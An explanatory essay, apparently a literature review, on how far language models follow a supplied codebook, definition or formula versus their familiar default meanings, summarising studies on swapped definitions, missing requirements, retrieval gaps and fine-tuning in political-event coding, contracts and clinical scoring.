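# How far a language model's judgements depend on being told which framework to apply, and what it does when it is not told

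## What it means for a model to apply a framework

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by producing words that are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people often use them to make judgements. A political scientist has one sort news reports by type of event, a teacher has one grade essays, and a lawyer describes some facts and asks whether they amount to negligence. Each of these tasks has a framework, which is a set of definitions, criteria or steps, external to the model, that determines how the case should be decided. A rubric is a framework for scoring work, usually a list of criteria with levels or points. Social scientists use codebooks, which Halterman and Keith (2024) describe in *Codebook LLMs* as documents that define concepts precisely and set out how to label texts.

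Frameworks can define the same ordinary word differently. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A rally supporting a senator is therefore a protest under the first definition but not the second. If someone asks a model only whether a report describes a protest, the model will answer, but the request does not specify which definition to use.

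### What the model receives

A prompt is the input that guides a model's output. In *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) identify its common parts: a directive (the instruction or question), sometimes worked examples, and sometimes additional information that the task needs. A framework's text can be included as additional information. For large jobs, people write a prompt template, a fixed text with a slot where a program inserts each case. If the template omits a definition, every prompt made from it will omit that definition too.

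The user's message is seldom the whole input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages from different sources. OpenAI can add system messages, and the developer of an application can add developer messages. The end user typically sees only part of the list and may not know that these messages exist. A system prompt is standing text of this sort, placed before anything the user types. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with one, which provides current information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic's periodic updates to that text do not apply to the API, the interface through which programmers send text to the model directly. Two people can therefore type the same question but send the model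 different inputs, and a question that names no framework may still reach the model alongside other instructions.

### An answer as a draw from a distribution

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software picks one, often with some randomness. What a model has for a given case is thus a spread of probabilities over possible answers, and the answer on the screen is one draw from it. In symbols:

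P(answer | case, instruction, framework)

The bar means "given". The case might be a news report, the instruction a request to name the type of event, and the framework the text of a codebook, or nothing at all. (Randomness in the draw is one reason why the same input can produce different answers on different occasions, a kind of inconsistency that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the faults of current systems.)

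*Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2023) describes the task in almost this form. The correct label for a sentence is the one with the highest probability given the sentence, the guideline and K, the prior knowledge of the concepts. This knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, so it is present whatever the prompt contains. A framework in the prompt therefore acts on a model that already associates something with the framework's words.

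*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment in which an instruction shifted the probabilities a model gave to different words. The researchers told the model that one common word now meant another (that "letter" means "mouse", say) and had it complete sentences such as one about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over 870 word pairs, the probability of the completion that fits the redefinition rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary completion fell from 18% to 2%. The remaining 39% or so was on other words.

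In the sense that an outsider can check, a model applies a framework if, when given it, the model gives the answers the framework requires, including in cases where it would otherwise have answered differently. This definition covers the model's behaviour and leaves open what goes on inside it.

### Why there is a default answer

A model's default answer to a case is the one it gives when the prompt supplies no framework. This answer comes mainly from two stages of training.

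In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. A word's common uses dominate that text, so they dominate the model's predictions. The model associates the label "protest" with how millions of news stories used the word, and few of those stories followed a codebook's definition.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting web pages is a different goal from doing what a user asks. A later stage of training is meant to make models better at the second. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, on which the researchers trained the model, and then ranked competing answers that models had produced. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second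 model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The procedure rewards answers that people generally like, and Ouyang and colleagues stated that these people were mostly their labellers and researchers. It does not reward following an unusual definition from somebody's codebook unless the prompt includes that definition.

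Developers also choose some defaults, such as those for tone, depth and format. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls these the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer has not specified a preference, and gives predictability as the reason for having them. A model's default sense of what counts as a protest more likely comes from associations learned in pre-training.

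### Absent, named, stated

Researchers can separate a model's default from the framework by using three prompt conditions. In the absent condition, the prompt does not mention the framework, as in "Does this report describe a protest?" In the named condition, the prompt gives only the framework's name, as in "Does this report describe a protest under the CAMEO scheme?" In the stated condition, the prompt contains the framework's full text.

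A model's answer when it is not told which framework to apply shows which one it uses by default. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without the definition of a key term, and treat its answer without the definition as its default reading.

Naming a framework can help a model only as far as training has already taught it what the framework contains. Wu and Xiao ran a related test, in which they supplied a term and its domain rather than the name of a framework. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked DeepSeek V4 Flash questions that depended on them. The model got 70% right with no definition, 71% when it first wrote its own explanation of the term without seeing the source, and 97% with the source definition. Invented vocabularies are the worst case for recall, and a model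 will surely do better with a famous legal test, but a research team's private codebook is much closer to an invented vocabulary than to a famous test.

Halterman and Keith observe that researchers often give a model only a codebook's category labels or brief definitions, which falls between naming a framework and stating it in full. Leaving out the rest can change how a case is classified. One codebook they use, for political violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that turns violent. A clarification adds that neither group can be a state force. The codebook's own example is an angry mob that beat police officers after a raid on a gambling den. This looks like a riot under the one-sentence definition, but the clarification makes it a "violent political demonstration".

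### Dependence on content and dependence on wording

A user who supplies a framework wants the model's answers to depend on the framework's content, but not on its wording. Suppose an instruction reads "Do not count violent events as protests." If the user deletes "not", the answers on violent events should flip, and a model whose answers didn't respond to such changes would be useless for the purpose. If the user instead rewrites the sentence as "Violent events fall outside the category of protest", the answers should stay the same. If they change, the model depends on wording. Both edits alter the text on which the model conditions, so conditioning alone doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to the first edit and ignore the second.

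The line between rewording an instruction and changing its meaning is less clear in practice than in this example. "Count only peaceful events" differs slightly in meaning from the instruction it seems to paraphrase, because a careful reader might judge a march that ends with broken windows and no injuries to be neither violent nor peaceful. When a model seems sensitive to wording, it is sometimes responding reasonably to a small change in meaning.

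When a prompt leaves out a requirement, a model can show both kinds of dependence. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The researchers wrote 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and tested models with each requirement present or missing. Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when it was missing, which is dependence on content. But when the researchers changed other parts of the prompt, the rate for a missing requirement also varied more than twice as much as the rate for a stated one. A model's default can therefore shift with text that has no bearing on the question.

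### A hundred news reports

Suppose a codebook excludes violent events from "protest", and a researcher has a model label 100 news reports as protest or not. For 80 of them, common sense and the codebook lead to the same label, because 50 describe peaceful marches and 30 describe things like council meetings that nobody would call protests. The other 20 describe demonstrations that turned violent, which are protests by common sense but not under the codebook.

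Those 20 are the discriminating cases, where the framework and the default answer disagree. Adherence is the share of these cases in which the model gives the answer the framework requires. The table gives scores for three imaginary models.

| Model | Correct on the 80 shared cases | Correct on the 20 discriminating cases | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the codebook and uses common sense | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
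| Uses the codebook but makes careless errors | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| Answers "not a protest" every time | 30 | 20 | 50% | 100% |

The model that ignores the codebook has an accuracy of 80% and an adherence of 0 out of 20. The careless model has the same accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy could not tell them apart. But their errors distort the results in very different ways. The careless model's mistakes are scattered over all kinds of report, whereas the other model puts every violent demonstration into a category that the researcher defined to exclude them.

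The arithmetic generalises. If a share d of the cases is discriminating, then

accuracy = (1 − d) × (accuracy on shared cases) + d × adherence

If d is 5%, a model could score 95% without reading the codebook. The closer a framework is to common sense, the weaker a high score is as evidence that the model used it.

Adherence is also not enough on its own. The correct answer in all 20 discriminating cases is "not a protest", so the model that always gives that answer gets them all right while missing every peaceful march. And the 20 cases are discriminating only if common sense is this model's default. To check that, the researcher has to run the reports without the framework.

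Ordinary samples may contain few cases that show whether a model is applying the framework it was given, so researchers sometimes construct them. Fonseca and Cohen swapped definitions between labels, so that "Background" might have the definition of "Conclusion". A model that follows the supplied definition then gives a different answer from one that relies on the label's usual meaning.

### Four views and where they part

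One view is that stating the framework is enough. Evidence for it includes Wu and Xiao's finding that GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra followed a stated redefinition of a word on 95.0% and 99.8% of test items. A rival view is that familiar meanings override a stated framework, or at least still influence the answer, as they did in all 11 open-weight model settings tested in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026). Others hold that wording affects the answer as much as content does, so a result obtained with one phrasing may not hold with another. A fourth view is that filling gaps with common sense is useful, because no framework covers every case and Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements that nobody had written down.

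These four positions address different questions. The dispute between stated frameworks and familiar meanings concerns cases where the two give different answers and the full text is in the prompt. The result may vary by model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on only 63.0% of the items that the two GPT models handled so well, which raises the question of whether more capable models remove the problem. People who stress wording doubt that a test with a single phrasing can settle the matter for any model. Whether gap-filling is helpful or a fault depends on what the model falls back on when the framework is absent or incomplete, whether it shows the user that something other than the framework decided the case, and how much is at stake. A guess that improves a travel itinerary may be unacceptable in a decision about someone's grant.

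## The view that stating the framework is enough

When a model misapplies a framework, the simplest explanation is that nobody gave it the framework. On this view, capable models follow the definitions in their prompts, so most failures occur because the prompt writer left the definitions out, and adding the codebook to the prompt fixes them. This is right only if a model reliably follows the definition when it has it and has no other reliable way to reach the right answer when it doesn't. Wu and Xiao tested both conditions. Their study provides the best evidence for the view, but it also contains the figure that is hardest to reconcile with it.

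### Following a definition that is in the prompt

GPT-6-astra scored 99.8% and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0% on the redefinition test, which used 1,244 items from Inverse Scaling, a collection of tasks that McKenzie and colleagues published in 2023 to show where larger models do worse. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, both models used the ordinary meaning on about 98% of the items. Almost all the items were therefore discriminating cases, and the redefinitions must have produced the answers in the first run.

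DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 63.0%, so the view depends partly on which models count as "capable". Its predecessor, V4 Flash, reached 97% accuracy on Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies once it had the definitions. The two tests used different questions and different versions of the model, so the gap has no single explanation, but it suggests that a model that does well with one kind of definition may not do well with another.

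### What happens when the definition is missing

The invented vocabularies let the researchers control what each word meant. Before generating any text, they sorted the terms into three classes: common words with a new meaning, invented words, and common words with their usual meaning. A model then drafted four-option questions about the terms, and other models answered them without seeing the definitions. The table gives their error rates.

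| Class of term | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The redefined common words caused the most errors, which fits the idea that models fall back on a familiar meaning when one is available. If unfamiliarity were the problem, the invented words would have caused the most, since they are the rarest. GPT-6-astra did better than DeepSeek in every row, but its top and bottom rows are 32 points apart, compared with 29 for DeepSeek, so it was better at answering questions in general but no better at making up for a missing redefinition.

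Real documents redefine words too. One distribution agreement in CUAD, a collection of 510 commercial contracts, defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to notify the manufacturer of unauthorized use of the Trademarks. If another company uses a confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A, the distributor does not have to report it, because the duty covers only the listed names. Someone who had read only the reporting clause would probably say that the distributor must report it, because manufacturers usually want to know about lookalikes. GPT-5.6-terra answered this question correctly only when it was given the definition.

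The reporting clause gives no sign that the term has a narrow meaning. Wu and Xiao explain this by common ground, the knowledge that writers assume their readers share. The drafter assumed that readers would know the contract's definitions, and so had no reason to repeat them in every clause. A model given only the clause has no common ground with the drafter beyond general usage.

The model may never receive a definition that the user supplied, because many systems search a long document and pass only a few passages to the model. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments on the contracts, the relevant definition appeared in only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages. A user who had uploaded the whole contract would reasonably believe that the model had the framework. When the researchers added definitions of the terms they detected, accuracy on 1,200 questions rose from 82.1% to 88.2%.

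### Why the model's own definition does not help

On the invented vocabularies, asking DeepSeek V4 Flash to define the term first raised its accuracy only from 70% to 71%, whereas giving it the source's definition raised it to 97%. Across 761 questions, the source's definition corrected 209 errors and made 6 right answers wrong, while the model's own explanation corrected 86 errors and made 79 right answers wrong. The model's explanation helped so little because it contained only what the model already associated with the word, which didn't include the trading desk's decision to use it differently.

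Accuracy depended little on who wrote the explanation. It was 95% when a model drafted the explanation from the source text, so a paraphrase can work well if its writer has seen the original.

Some of the improvement may have come from matching words. On 456 of these questions, a crude rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the drafted explanation gives the keyed answer 69% of the time. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where word overlap gave no clue to the answer for any of the three explanations. Accuracy on those questions was still higher with the source's definition (91%) than with no definition (62%), but it was lower with the model's own (54%).

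### Naming a framework and stating it

When a prompt only names a framework, the model has to supply the content from memory. Such prompts are still commonly recommended. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns clinicians that vague prompts produce generic answers, and suggests asking for drug options "per 2023 ADA and KDIGO guidelines", which cover diabetes and kidney disease. That prompt is much better than one that mentions no guideline, but it contains none of the guidelines' text, so clinicians would need to check the output against trusted databases, as the paper also advises.

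*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model can lose when the prompt leaves out the formula it should apply. MedCalc-Bench is a set of tasks in which a model reads a patient's notes and works out a clinical score, such as an estimate of kidney function. The standard prompt asks for the score without giving the formula. Adding the formula and its scoring rules raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 cases. On a sample of 275 cases, GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 85.5%.

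Some of the errors without the formula occurred because several scores have more than one valid version. CKD-EPI, a formula for kidney function, has 2009 and 2021 versions. A model that recalls the older one and calculates correctly will still be wrong if the user meant the newer one. Better recall won't solve this problem, because a model that knows both versions still has to guess which one the user wants.

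The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The longer prompt also included an instruction to treat the supplied formula as authoritative and required a different form of answer, so the formula was not the only change. GLM-4.6V may have used Python for some of the baseline arithmetic, which would make its starting score too high. Krohn-Grimberghe also did not run the comparison on any frontier models, which would presumably recall more formulas.

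Identifying the right framework can be much easier than recalling what is in it. In *MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical decisions, a small classifier picked the relevant guideline from a description of the patient with 98% accuracy. Most of the models tested still did better when the prompt included the guideline's decision tree. In one case, a model without the tree gave a plausible rationale but overlooked the patient's complete response to treatment in the lungs, on which the guideline's recommendation depended.

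Codebooks allow a similar comparison, between a prompt with only the category names and one that also defines them. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on classifying political events into 15 categories. The measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The average was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases added. When the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, the full codebook raised the score only slightly, from 0.893 with names alone to 0.914.

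The words "threaten", "protest" and "yield" would not be enough for most people to work out how the codebook's finer categories apply to a hunger strike. The codebook classes an activist's announcement of a hunger strike as a threat, the strike itself as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding.

Giving a model the full codebook does not always improve its score. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared category names with full codebooks on several sets of political texts. For Llama-3.3-70B, the codebook on political violence in Pakistan raised weighted F1, which counts common categories more, from 0.591 to 0.704. With the Crowd Counting Consortium's protest codebook, the score fell from 0.664 to 0.652. Names like "rally" and "march" probably convey most of what is in that codebook, so its definitions add little. Mishra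 and colleagues also swapped definitions between labels, and the models rarely followed the swap, which is evidence for the rival view that models rely on the familiar meanings of labels.

### How much has to be stated

Stating a framework at greater length does not always improve a model's judgements. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested Google's Gemini models on patient scenarios built from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The models consistently did better with condensed excerpts of the guidance than with the full articles. Web search helped them with scenarios written to depend on regional differences or recent changes in the guidance, but they still did much worse than with the right guideline in the prompt.

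Law is a harder case for the view. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) asked models to write full legal opinions on 81 German public-law exam cases and scored the opinions out of 100. Supplying the statutes cited in the reference solutions raised the scores of the seven models they tried by only 2 to 6 points. Across 32 models, those that more accurately recited a statutory provision when given its name also wrote the better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). The small gains from supplying the statutes count against reading this correlation as evidence that missing text is what holds the weaker models back.

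The most likely reading is that good recitation goes with broader legal training. An exam opinion requires the writer to spot the issues, say what each provision requires and apply it to the facts. The wording of a statute supplies only part of that. Stating the whole framework for such a task would require something closer to a textbook.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

If missing definitions cause most errors, a user would want some sign that one is missing, but asking the question again often doesn't provide it. Wu and Xiao took 229 questions on the invented vocabularies that DeepSeek V4 Flash had answered wrongly without a definition, and drew ten more answers to each with more randomness. On 93 questions (41%), all ten answers repeated the same mistake. A majority vote was still wrong on 142. Voting helped least with redefined common words, leaving 65% of the errors uncorrected,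 compared with 43% for words with their usual meaning.

(On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten new answers were correct. That is odd if the first answer was the one the model found most probable, so the two runs may have differed in more than randomness.)

The model's confidence was not a much better warning of wrong answers. Wu and Xiao measured it with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated as less certain than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. For redefined common words, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.56 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.46. This makes sense if the model knows an ordinary meaning for the word and has no clue that the document uses another.

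Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, scored 0.64 on the invented vocabularies without definitions and 0.82 with drafted definitions. The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Even taken at face value, they mean Jev's confidence became a useful signal only once it had the definitions.

A second model is not an independent check either. On the shared questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78% of the errors that GPT-6-astra made, while we would expect 29% if their errors were unrelated. Some of that overlap must come from hard questions. But two models that learned the same ordinary meaning from similar text will tend to agree on it, and a user could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

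### The errors that definitions leave in place

In real contracts, stating the definition worked much less well. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions about CUAD contracts, first without the contract's definition and then with it quoted. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.0%. With the definitions, the model corrected 163 of its 320 original errors and still got the other 157 questions wrong. It also missed 83 questions that it had previously answered correctly.

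Errors in the answer key account for some of this. A model drafted the questions and answers, and nobody has checked most of them. Two models compared 20 contract questions with their sources, and both confirmed the stored answer on only 13. For the invented vocabularies, both confirmed 18 of 20. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions from across the study, chosen mostly because the checking models had disagreed, and judged 14 to be invalid or unsupported by the available source. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that applies the definition correctly is marked wrong, and the definition appears to have made its performance worse.

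The repair rate of one half does not apply to contracts in general, because the 1,500 questions over-represent those that a small model had found difficult. On a separate set of 671 questions built around the definitions, the contract's wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. The study also does not show how often definitions decide the questions people ask in practice, since all its diagnostic questions were multiple-choice and targeted the boundaries of terms. On ContractNLI, a public test of whether a contract supports a given statement, adding definitions improved accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

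Wu and Xiao had a model sort the 157 remaining errors by apparent cause. It attributed 39 to defective questions and 50 to definitions that were insufficient or depended on material elsewhere. It judged that another 53 followed the usual meaning despite the definition in the prompt, and the last 15 had another label or none. The researchers warn that these labels don't establish the real causes. A defender of the view can argue that the 50 are consistent with it, because a definition that refers to an exhibit is not fully stated until the exhibit is in the prompt too. But if the view is right, a capable model should rarely make errors like the 53, which are about a sixth of the original errors if the labels are roughly right.

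Claiming the 50 weakens the view. If "stated" means that the prompt contains everything relevant to the case, then any failure can be blamed on an omission, and no experiment could count against the view. Some frameworks can't meet that standard anyway. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a codebook for statements in which speakers claim credit. The codebook does not settle whether describing a good outcome that the speaker helped to produce counts as claiming credit, and different models can resolve the question differently. Even with the whole codebook in the prompt, a model would have to decide such a case by some premise of its own, perhaps without disclosing it. The codebook's author left that gap, and a better prompt can fill it only by adding a rule that the codebook does not contain.

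## The view that familiar meanings win even when the framework is stated

GPT-5.6-terra seemed to make some of its errors on contracts by following a term's ordinary meaning, even though Wu and Xiao had put the contract's definition in the prompt. On the rival view, we should expect such errors, because a familiar word is enough for the model to produce an answer, whether or not it uses the definition.

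### The concept and the codebook's version of it

Much of the recent work on this problem builds on *Codebook LLMs*. Halterman and Keith borrow a distinction from measurement theory in political science between a background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a word like "protest", and a systematized concept, the precise version a researcher wants to count and sets out in a codebook. A model given the whole codebook may still answer from the background concept, and adding more text to the prompt does not obviously help.

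Codebooks differ on more than whether supportive rallies count as protests. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four real codebooks. ACLED, a dataset on armed conflict and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes online protests, labour strikes and violence by the protesters. The Crowd Counting Consortium sets no minimum size and includes online and violent protests. A model that applies the same definition of protest under every codebook will be wrong under some of them.

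### Testing whether the definitions matter

Halterman and Keith proposed evaluating a model in five stages. The researcher puts the codebook into a standard format, runs tests that need no hand-labelled documents, scores the model on a hand-labelled sample, analyses its errors, and trains it on labelled examples if it still does badly. They tried this on four open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The codebooks covered protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and the policies in party manifestos.

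Three of the four models did well on the easiest tests. They could usually name a category when given its exact definition from the codebook, so they could find the definitions in the prompt. On real documents, the best weighted F1 scores were only 0.65 for protests, 0.57 for Pakistan and 0.21 for manifestos.

Halterman and Keith changed the codebook to see how the models' answers changed, because low scores alone don't show that a model is ignoring definitions. In one test, they added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both the rule and the elephant are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly in all four combinations of changed and unchanged codebook and document. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly.

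Two other tests changed the category names. One replaced them with uninformative labels such as "LABEL_1", and the other shuffled them so that each name appeared with a different category's definition. A model that relied only on the definitions would do as well as it did with the original names, but both models did worse. In another comparison, Mistral-7B's score rose when the researchers deleted a definition and left only the name.

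Individual errors fit the same pattern. Mistral-7B labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also labelled a news story as a rally when the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.53 to 0.82 on Pakistan, from 0.65 to 0.72 on protests and from 0.15 to 0.38 on manifestos. Halterman and Keith recommend fine-tuning when prompting isn't good enough. The scores don't show whether the trained models had learned to use the codebook or just which labels its human coders tended to give.

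### Mixed results from larger models

Fonseca and Cohen had already tested swapped definitions in 2023, on some much larger models. Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave the ordinary labels about as often with swapped definitions as with correct ones. Llama-2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed some of their answers to fit the swap, but Falcon-180B behaved like the small models despite its size. GPT-3.5's adherence to the swapped definitions ranged from almost none to about 90%, depending on the pair of concepts.

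In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tried every possible assignment of definitions to labels. In one task, the model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). They scored answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and averaged 0.74 across the incorrect assignments.

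GPT-4's score of 0.74 means that it mostly kept the ordinary meanings if the original labels count as correct, but that it mostly followed the definitions if the reassigned labels do. The paper treats a fall in the score as a sign that models use the definitions, which makes sense only if the original labels are correct. On that scoring, a model that followed every misplaced definition would average about −0.2, far below GPT-4's score, because three of the five wrong assignments leave one definition in place and would score 0, while the other two leave none and would score −0.5. Some of the paper's conclusions support the first reading and others the second, but the first fits its method better.

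Mohammadi and colleagues also changed the definitions themselves. When they loosened "entailment" so that the second sentence only had to be possibly true, GPT-4 still scored 0.83, the same as with the correct definition, so the change seems to have affected few of its answers. When the definitions were flatly wrong, GPT-4 declined to answer, unlike the three smaller models. This is awkward for researchers because codebooks often shift ordinary usage slightly but rarely contradict it outright.

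### Putting every definition under another name

Mishra and colleagues designed their swap so that each answer shows which mapping it matches, if any. Suppose a codebook has the categories rally, march and demonstration. The researchers print the definition of a rally under the name "march", that of a march under "demonstration", and that of a demonstration under "rally". If human coders labelled a news report as a rally, the answer "march" follows the supplied definition, "rally" keeps the original mapping, and "demonstration" matches neither.

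They did this to the three codebooks Halterman and Keith used, with ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents for each codebook. The table gives the average results for Mistral-7B. Its last column is the share of answers that would match the definition if the model picked labels at random.

| Codebook | Kept original mapping | Followed definition | Other label | No valid label | Definition match by guessing |
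|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 55.8% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 20.9% | 12.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 30.3% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

In all three cases, the model kept the original mapping more often than it followed the definitions, and it followed the definitions close to as often as it would have by guessing. The protest result is the clearest, perhaps because names like "rally" and "march" are so informative. For Pakistan, though, it is hard to say that the familiar meanings prevailed, since two thirds of the answers matched neither mapping.

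We should compare these percentages with how well Mistral-7B classifies documents when the codebook is intact, rather than with 100%, because a model can't follow rearranged definitions more accurately than that. Mistral-7B makes many mistakes even with the intact codebook, where its weighted F1 on the three development sets was 0.64, 0.55 and 0.42. Even so, 10.8% is far below what it could manage on protests.

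A larger model did not fix the problem. On a smaller test with 200 documents and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B kept the original mapping on 57.0% of protest reports and followed the definition on 24.5%. The figures were 45.0% and 24.5% for Pakistan, and 49.5% and 0% for manifestos. Llama gave fewer answers that matched neither mapping than Mistral-7B did on the same documents, but it also kept the original mapping much more often on Pakistan and manifestos.

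He and colleagues found something similar with their four small models. Weighted F1 against the swapped mapping ranged from 0.064 to 0.191, depending on the prompting method. The fuller codebook, which had improved ordinary performance, scored slightly lower here than the short one (0.081 against 0.105). But the researchers had left some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, so the prompts contained contradictions beyond the swap, and they warn that the result does not isolate the effect of familiar names.

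In the test with uninformative names such as "LABEL_1", the models scored 0.566 when given short definitions, not far below their ordinary accuracy of 0.612 on the same documents. With a few labelled examples and no definitions, they scored 0.152. So these models can use definitions when a name is uninformative, but they rarely set aside a name's familiar meaning when the definition conflicts with it.

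Category names don't explain every error a model makes when applying a codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* also tested a model with the category names hidden. On the codebook for claiming credit, each category's score stayed close to its score with the names visible, which suggests that the names did not cause most of the confusion there.

### Why fine-tuning raised accuracy but generally not adherence

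Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human labels for each of the three codebooks. Ordinary performance improved in all six resulting models. When they swapped the definitions again, the models kept the original mapping more often than before fine-tuning, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

Adherence mostly did not improve. It fell by 3.9 points for Mistral and 3.0 points for Llama on protests, and showed no clear change in three other cases. The only reliable gain was 2.0 points for Llama on manifestos, but agreement with the original mapping rose more there.

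The likely explanation is that fine-tuning rewards the model for producing the label that the human coders chose. If the definition of "rally" is the same in every training example, the model can reduce its errors by learning what documents labelled "rally" look like, and it gains nothing from checking the definition. Halterman and Keith included the same codebook in every training example, so the gains they measured could also have come from the model learning the coders' habits.

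This matters little if the codebook stays fixed and the coders applied it well, but if the researchers later revise a definition, the trained model may keep applying the old one. Training a model on many codebooks that define the same term differently might teach it to check the definition it is given, but Mishra and colleagues trained each model on a single codebook.

### Examples in the prompt can override definitions

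Labelled examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Mishra and colleagues retrieved the training documents most similar to each new document and added them, with their labels, to the prompt. On the Pakistan test set, 20 such examples raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 from 0.548 to 0.774. But taking the most common label among the 20 examples, without using a language model, scored 0.760. Most of the improvement came from the labels of similar documents, not from better use of the codebook.

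The researchers swapped two labels on the examples, leaving the texts unchanged, to test how strongly the examples steered the answers. For Pakistan, the labels were "assassination" and "terrorism". The table shows how often answers switched from one swapped label to the other, first with only the relabelled examples in the prompt and then with the correct codebook added.

| Model | Codebook | Relabelled examples only | With the correct codebook |
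|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | US protests | 64% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | Violence in Pakistan | 70% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | Party manifestos | 45% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | US protests | 69% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Violence in Pakistan | 89% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Party manifestos | 71% | 9% |

The codebook clearly had some influence, especially on Llama-3.3-70B, but on Pakistan neither model resisted the wrong examples much. (The longer prompt also contained a list of valid labels, so the definitions may not deserve all the credit.)

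Examples can also bring a model's answers closer to the stated framework. When every definition had a new name but the examples still carried the old labels, Mistral-7B scored only about 0.02 against the new mapping. When the examples carried the new labels too, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. This is a reason to relabel the examples whenever a definition changes. But the improvement isn't evidence that the model was using the definitions, since it could have learned the new mapping from the examples alone.

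### Whether a swap is a fair test

The obvious objection is that these models are weak by current standards. Halterman and Keith expected newer models to beat their results quickly. Mishra and colleagues mainly used a 7-billion-parameter model, and their largest had 70 billion parameters. By contrast, GPT-6-astra followed 99.8% of the stated redefinitions in Wu and Xiao's test.

No political scientist would define a rally as a march, so a human coder who received a swapped codebook would suspect a mistake and ask about it. The model can't ask and has to return a label, so keeping the original one may be a sensible guess about what the researcher meant. GPT-4's refusal to work with flatly wrong definitions looks like a reasonable response to the same problem. He and colleagues did not give their swapped codebooks to human coders, so we don't know how much better people would do.

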